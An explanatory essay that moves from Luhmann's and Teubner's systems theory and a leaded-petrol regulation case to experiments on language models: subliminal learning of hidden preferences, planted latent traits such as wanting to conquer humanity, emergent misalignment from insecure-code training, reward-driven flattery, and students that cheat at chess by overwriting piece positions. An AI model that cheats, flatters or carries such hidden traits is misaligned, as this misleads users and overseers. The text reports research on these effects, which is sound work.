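The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) applied the theory to whole societies. He held that the economy, law, politics, science and other parts of modern society are closed systems made of communications, and that people are part of these systems' surroundings. Each system sorts communications using its own pair of opposites. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, the economy paying from not paying, and politics government from opposition.

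In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, the legal scholar Gunther Teubner (1984) explains what closure means for law. Judges justify decisions by rules, and the rules are valid because decisions apply them. A legal system becomes self-producing to the extent that references to its own rules replace references to religion or politics. Disputes from the rest of society still reach the courts as cases, but the courts deal with them only in legal terms.

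Suppose a court fines a factory for polluting a river. The discharge is illegal in law, the fine is a cost in the company's accounts, and the environment minister can present it to parliament as an achievement. Luhmann called the effect of one system on another "irritation" and the lasting links between systems "structural coupling". A contract, for example, is both a legal obligation and an economic exchange.

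Maturana disliked this extension. In a conversation that Heiseler (2008) recorded in Berlin, he thanked Luhmann for making him famous but complained that Luhmann "left out human beings". *The Observer*, a commentary on Maturana's ideas, shows how much people mattered to his own account of society. Its members are people who can come to recognise that they are "under social abuse", which could not happen in a society made of communications.

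Another reason for doubt is that molecules in a cell make other molecules, whereas a question produces an answer only if somebody hears it and replies. Luhmann knew that communication needs people, but he placed them outside the system, which makes it hard to say what produces the communication. Teubner was more cautious and used the theory as a "strictly heuristic device".

### Can politics steer the economy?

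Luhmann concluded that politics can steer only itself, and he compared economic policy to a rain dance. He accepted that political decisions have enormous effects on society, but denied that these effects count as steering or that anyone can steer them.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf answered Luhmann at a conference in Darmstadt in September 1988, and Hepp and Schmidt (2017) reprint the reply in *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*. Scharpf listed cases in which policy had changed what other systems did. Oil companies sold unleaded petrol when environmental law required it. Schools introduced the "new maths" after political intervention and later dropped it. British efforts to contain health spending had in practice left older patients without organ transplants and expensive machines. Scharpf called such examples trivial, and said he had chosen clear ones because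 Luhmann never drew a sharp line between steering and mere influence.

Scharpf also explained how steering could work between systems that operate in different terms. Governments deal with people and organisations, which belong to several systems at once. A company, for example, has both a legal and a finance department. A finance minister need not speculate in currencies to foresee how speculators will react to a devaluation. In his view, a sector is easier to steer if it consists of formal organisations that depend on law and public money. But a very well organised sector can also block what the government wants, and markets that cross borders escape national control.

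Scharpf conceded that failures of steering, and decisions not to try, outnumber successes. Scharpf (1991) also granted that state socialism had shown that science and the economy stop performing well when politics tries to run them directly by its own logic. This supports Luhmann, but it concerns only one way of governing, and his claim covered all of them.

Some of the dispute is about what "steering" means. If it means intervening on purpose and getting roughly the intended result, as it did for Scharpf, a few good cases refute the claim that steering never happens. If it means replacing the economy's own way of working with politics, the claim may be true, but hardly anyone thought otherwise.

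After the oil shocks of the 1970s, some European countries kept nearly full employment with fairly stable prices, while others had mass unemployment and rising inflation. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, admit that these differences could equally justify opposite conclusions. Luhmann could treat the successes as chance variation, whereas Mayntz and Scharpf looked for the conditions that produced them. The countries differed in their unions, central banks and industries as well as their policies, and no government could repeat the decade under a different policy for comparison.

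Mayntz and Scharpf compare national economic policy to a regatta in which unequal boats with unreliable compasses try to hold a rough course. Nobody can guarantee an arrival time, but a crew can still steer a yacht, unlike a drifting raft. They also admit that national governments had lost much of their control over the economy since the 1970s, as Luhmann's thesis would suggest. They attribute this to governments' decisions to remove capital controls and trade barriers. If they are right, the loss of control was a result of policy, though it may still be very difficult to reverse.

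### How regulation fails

Teubner accepted more of Luhmann's theory than Scharpf did. He argued that lawmakers wrongly assume a goal leads directly to a law, and the law to the desired behaviour. In his view, law can only stimulate a system's self-regulation from outside and cannot control what follows.

Teubner (1984), in *After legal instrumentalism?*, went on to describe what can go wrong, which became known as the regulatory trilemma. As Krimpedia's *Trilema regulatório* summarises it, regulation can fail in three ways:

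- **The law has no effect,** because its logic does not match that of the activity it regulates. A company may treat a small fine as a running cost and continue as before.
- **The law damages what it regulates,** by making informal ways of life bureaucratic and turning them into matters of money. A daughter who looks after her father may have to record her hours to qualify for an allowance.
- **The law damages itself,** by taking on so many political, economic and educational aims that it loses its own standards. Judges may end up deciding what a school should teach.

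The list is useful to anyone drafting a law, but the second failure is hard to reconcile with strict closure, because a law that can turn family care into paid, recorded work has greatly changed another system. Teubner can reply that the effect was unintended, so the law disrupted family life without steering it. If so, the problem is poor prediction, which a better-informed lawmaker might avoid.

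Teubner's remedy, in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, was "reflexive law", which is not responsible for outcomes and only sets up and corrects democratic forms of self-regulation. Labour law often works like this. It sets out who may bargain over pay and what happens if talks break down, but leaves the wage to the two sides. The directive anorexia therapists did something in between. They set the parents a goal and left them to find the means.

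Choosing the procedure can also affect the outcome. A law that allows strikes tends to produce different wages from one that forbids them, and lawmakers usually know this. In *Irritation Design*, Mölders (2021) concludes that steering is still a workable idea if it is understood as getting others, who have their own peculiar ways of working, to solve society's problems.

### Lead in petrol

Scharpf gave no figures for unleaded petrol, but the American case has good ones. Refiners added lead because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, mainly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that most new cars were about to have. It also limited the lead in leaded petrol, and in the 1980s it tightened the limit sharply:

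| From | Limit, in grams per US gallon of leaded petrol |
|---|---|
| November 1982 | 1.1 |
| July 1985 | 0.5 |
| January 1986 | 0.1 |

National surveys found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991.

The economy responded in economic terms, as Luhmann would expect. For several years refiners could trade the right to add lead, so those that could remove it cheaply removed more and sold their allowances to others. This is close to Teubner's idea of law that works through self-regulation, except that the agency also set the overall limit from outside, and refiners met it. If the agency had stopped at 0.5 grams, refiners would have had little reason to go down to 0.1, since adding lead was still cheaper.

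The cause of the fall in blood lead is harder to establish. Over the same years, manufacturers also stopped sealing most food cans with lead solder, and the government banned lead in household paint. An experiment in Italy helped to separate the causes. In the late 1970s, researchers arranged for petrol in and around Turin to contain Australian mine lead with an unusual mix of isotopes. They looked for the same mix in people's blood and estimated that about a quarter of the lead in city adults' blood came directly from petrol. The share in American cities may have been different, and the method could miss lead from older petrol that had settled in soil and dust.

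The limit also left refiners to find another way to stop engines knocking, and many used more benzene and related compounds. Benzene causes leukaemia, so regulators later had to limit it too.

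## Experiments on training and prompting machine-learning systems

Researchers can return a neural network to a saved earlier state and start again, which is impossible with a family or an economy. They can also give the same text to two networks that differ only in their earlier training, or different text to exact copies of one network. Together, these experiments separate the effects of a system's structure from the effects of outside input.

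### A network in Maturana's terms

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the notation that splits a system's state into a quick part x and a slow part w, x is the text so far and the activations, the intermediate results that the model calculates from that text. The weights are w, and e is any text that arrives from outside. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a prompt changes only x and has no effect on the network after the conversation ends. Training changes w. In the simplest kind, a program compares the model's output with a target text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

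Maturana's 1978 definition of structural coupling requires lasting changes in a system's components. Training a model meets this requirement because it changes the weights, but a conversation of any length with a model whose weights are fixed does not.

Whether a memory file is part of the system depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a note that someone is vegetarian can change the recipes they get a month later, even if the weights stay the same. If the system is the network alone, the file belongs to its medium. If the system is the whole assistant, the file is another slow variable, and a history of changes to it can amount to structural coupling. A user can reverse such a change by deleting the note, but the effect of training on one conversation is hard to find and remove from the weights.

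Repeated retraining on users' data makes the coupling run both ways, because the model's answers affect what users ask for and approve of, and their approval affects the next version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened another reward that had limited flattery. A model can therefore adapt to one part of its medium, such as the ratings, while fitting the rest badly.

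### The same numbers, different students

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers, and used them to fine-tune (further train) a "student" model. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. The preference carried over when teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

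Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a preference for cats. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, named the cat in 3.1% of its answers, and the student did so in 91.1%. They also repeated a simpler version in which the teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has some extra outputs that nobody trains. The student sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs, without ever seeing a digit or a label:

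| Student | Digits it classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so the student with different starting weights had learned nothing about digits.

A network with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose that it outputs a number equal to u + v, and that its liking for cats is u. The teacher starts with both weights at 0, and training on cats raises u to 1, so its number is now 1. Two students learn to output the same number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training moves both by the same amount:

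| | Weights before (u, v) | Weights after (u, v) | Number after | Change in liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Student with the teacher's starting weights | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Student with other starting weights | 0, 3 | −1, 2 | 1 | −1 |

The same target makes one student like cats more and the other like them less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small steps. Let δ be the teacher's change in weights, and J the table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that starts where the teacher started sees a difference of about Jδ between the teacher's outputs and its own. One step of training, at learning rate η, then gives:

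student's change = η Jᵀ J δ

overlap with the teacher's change = η |Jδ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the training uses. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer reflects δ alone, and this guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is weak, because the overlap can be zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting weights were trained to copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow, simple student network confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher did, but two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. Transfer also weakened when the teacher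 had moved very far from the shared starting weights.

Later experiments showed that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small open models, some of which share their starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did:

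| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The preference can pass between quite different models, but the effect is usually much smaller.

Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in one model's original training. They predicted the amount of transfer well by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student and correcting for how close together the two points were. In a variant where students learned from the teacher's probabilities, a teacher from very early in training passed its preference to mature students, but mature teachers passed almost nothing to a student from that early stage.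 The student's structure therefore limits what any teacher can pass on.

Some of the effect depends on incidental details of that structure. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer stronger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student could take on a related trait more strongly than the trait its teacher had.

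The training procedure also affects whether a student model acquires its teacher's preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. When training could change every weight freely, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they used a low-rank adapter, which restricts the changes to very few directions, it did so 87% of the time. Both Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without adapters, contrary to an earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which had concluded from such differences that it exists only with them. In that paper's experiments, the preference often weakened or disappeared if the general instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing, so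 the student's behaviour depends on its present state as well as its weights.

These results are strong evidence that outside influences work through a system's structure. The same experiments also show that the outside specifies something, because they held the student fixed and varied the numbers. In the cat experiment by Li and colleagues, a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher named the cat in 2.9% of its answers, so the source of the numbers accounted for the difference between 2.9% and 91.1%.

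Training on another model's answers can pass on a skill as well as a preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar test, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions did not improve.

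### A difference that stays hidden until the prompt

Two models can behave alike and still differ in a way that only a particular prompt brings out. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced such pairs deliberately. They wrote encyclopedia entries, stories and news articles about three invented characters, each with two unrelated traits, and trained a model on them:

- **Acaciawl** loves owls and acacia trees.
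- **Quanquer** is fascinated by quantum mechanics and aims to conquer humanity.
- **Ducky** explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

After this training the model showed none of the second traits, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished it from the original. Hahm and colleagues then used a prompt that asked for the first trait only, such as a love of owls, and counted how often the second appeared:

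| Character | Second trait | Model trained on the documents | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers acacias | 56% | 0% |
| Quanquer | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% |
| Ducky | Discourages friendships | 45% | 0% |

This is Ashby's story of the dog that cringes at a passing car, with the documents in place of the earlier accident.

The link between the traits was fairly specific. When they fine-tuned the Quanquer model to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, it talked of conquest in only 10% of answers. Links could also form a chain. They added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, then fine-tuned the model only to explain science like a rubber duck. It recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had put ducks and whisky together.

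A developer who knew only about the last round of training would be badly surprised. Maturana's advice to look at the system's present structure, and not just at the latest outside event, is useful here. But the link came from the researchers, who chose both traits when they wrote the documents.

### Insecure code and its stated purpose

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has much wider effects. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and answered factual questions falsely. Training on the same sort of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

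The models started out the same, so this comparison is not another case of one event acting on different structures. The researchers changed the training text by adding a reason for the request, and the comparison shows that a few words from outside can determine what kind of lasting change a piece of code makes to a model.

The difference is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 still misbehaved after training on the teaching version if the test question resembled the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise treats the teaching version as producing a weaker form of the effect.

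Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine-tenths of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but about a quarter of its answers were harmful when the prompt asked for them to be written as code.

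Replications on other models hold the training text fixed and vary the model's structure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The amount of misalignment that insecure code produces therefore depends on the model being trained.

### How much a prompt specifies

In everyday use, the text people type clearly affects a chatbot's output. A current chatbot will reply in French if asked to, and would have replied in Welsh if asked for that instead. Causal specificity makes the comparison exact by measuring, in bits, how finely changes in a cause determine changes in its effect.

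Suppose that a user picks one of eight animals at random and types, "Reply only with this word", followed by the animal's name. If the model always complies, the specificity of the prompt is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it complies nine times out of ten and otherwise gives one of the other seven names at random, the figure falls to about 2.25 bits. Now suppose that the user chooses at random among eight ways of asking for the model's favourite animal, and that the model is equally likely to be one that always answers "cat" or one that always answers "owl":

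| Request | Specificity of the prompt | Specificity of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply only with this word", with eight possible words | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| "What is your favourite animal?", in eight wordings | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The same network works like a copying machine for one request and like an ignoring machine for the other.

The prompts about Acaciawl fall in between. If an experimenter uses the owl prompt half the time, its specificity for whether the model prefers acacias is about 0.36 bits in the model trained on the documents and zero in the original model, so training determined whether the prompt could have this effect.

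Engineers have also treated prompting as a control problem, that of finding an input that takes a system to a chosen state. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Aman Bhargava and colleagues (2023) searched for a few tokens to place before a Wikipedia passage so that the model's most likely next token would be the one that actually followed the passage. They succeeded more than 97% of the time with ten tokens or fewer. Short prompts could sometimes make even a very unlikely token the most likely one. The search tested candidate prompts on the model, so here too an outsider gained control by learning about the system's structure.

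Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, call prompting the main way people study and control language models. In one of their examples, adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved models' answers to mathematical problems. They admit that small changes in wording can have large and unexpected effects, but regard this as something to investigate by experiment. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, takes a more enactivist view, in which a prompt helps to produce an answer that was not already in the model. The prompt could still specify that answer, just as a knob can specify where a motorised gun points without the direction having been stored in the gun.

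A prompt can select among the things a model is able to do, but long enough training can add to them. In the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found no general instruction that made the original model count as well as the student did. They also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. When they asked the original model to make these predictions, only 3 of its 3,000 replies even had the right format of four whole numbers.

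### Whether some inner parts act as controllers

A thermostat has a dial, and a bacterium has enzymes that reset its receptors. Researchers have looked for something comparable in language models by studying their activations, which they treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied traits such as flattery. They recorded the activations while a model gave flattering answers and while it gave plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

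v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of v to the activations made the model flatter people more, and subtracting it made the model flatter them less. The projection of the activations onto v at the end of a prompt also predicted how flattering the answer would be.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, applied the same idea to students that had learned a preference from numbers. Their experiments resemble the ones that biologists used to find regulators in bacteria:

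- **Removing the suspected part.** They reset the student's activations along one direction to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the behaviour that fine-tuning had added.
- **Giving a false signal.** They added the same direction to the original model, which then showed the preference without any training.

The direction also helped explain why some preferences do not pass from teacher to student. For four animals, including the frog and the giraffe, adding the teacher's direction to the original model had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals from numbers either.

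A single direction does not fully explain these results. In the letter-counting experiment, the best direction Dubiński and colleagues found raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with the student's 59.8%, and it failed completely when the right answer was larger than any in the training examples. Hahm and colleagues made their model prefer acacias by adding a direction for owls. This still worked after they removed the owl direction's component along the acacia direction, so the link between the two must involve later steps in the calculation.

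These directions are real features of a model in the sense that changing them changes what it does. They are more like a dial setting than a thermostat, which detects and corrects changes in temperature. None of these experiments shows a part of the network that detects when the model has become less flattering than usual and restores the flattery. To find one, an experimenter would have to change the activations and check whether later layers reversed the change.

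Some evidence suggests that networks can compensate in this way. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off single layers in a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated. This might be regulation by a distinct part, but it might equally be what Bich and colleagues call dynamic stability, in which an entire network settles after a disturbance. To tell which, one would have to find the part that compensates and remove it without disrupting the rest.

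A much clearer control loop exists during training. In training on human feedback, as Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When control meets large language models*, people judge a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and a learning procedure adjusts the first model until its answers score well. In Powers's terms, the second network serves as the reference signal and comparator. If developers retrain it to prefer shorter answers, the main model's answers will get shorter. Developers normally leave the second network out of the finished product, so the loop that controlled the model's behaviour no longer runs, although its effects remain in the weights.

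### Instructing a model and giving it a goal

A person who types a request into a chatbot instructs it in the ordinary sense, because a different request would have produced a correspondingly different answer. A single round of training, however, can instruct a model in one respect and merely trigger a change in another, much as Spemann's organiser did in the newt. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the Quanquer model to be enthusiastic about quantum mechanics, their examples specified the enthusiasm. The same examples merely triggered the model's talk of conquering humanity, which depended on the text it had been trained on earlier. A developer who reports only the enthusiasm may therefore describe the training accurately but omit its most important effect.

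Saying that a developer gave a model a goal is a stronger claim, because the model has to pursue the goal when circumstances change, as a thermostat keeps a room warm in different weather. A few standard questions cannot establish this. In the fish recipes example, the model gave harmless answers about a road trip but did not always do so about a fishing trip.

The chess experiment in *Beyond Owls* comes closer to involving a goal. Dubiński and colleagues used a game in which a model could beat a powerful chess program only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered a teacher model's activations so that it always tried to cheat, then trained student models on lists of numbers the teacher produced. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from ordinary or randomly altered teachers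 tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

The assumption that a model is trying to win by any means will predict the students' moves better than the original model's. This difference comes from the weights, not from the observer, so it is evidence against the view that goals exist only in descriptions. But the students may have learned only a habit of overwriting files, rather than a goal of winning. An experimenter could test this by blocking the usual way of cheating to see whether they look for another, or by letting them win honestly to see whether they stop cheating.
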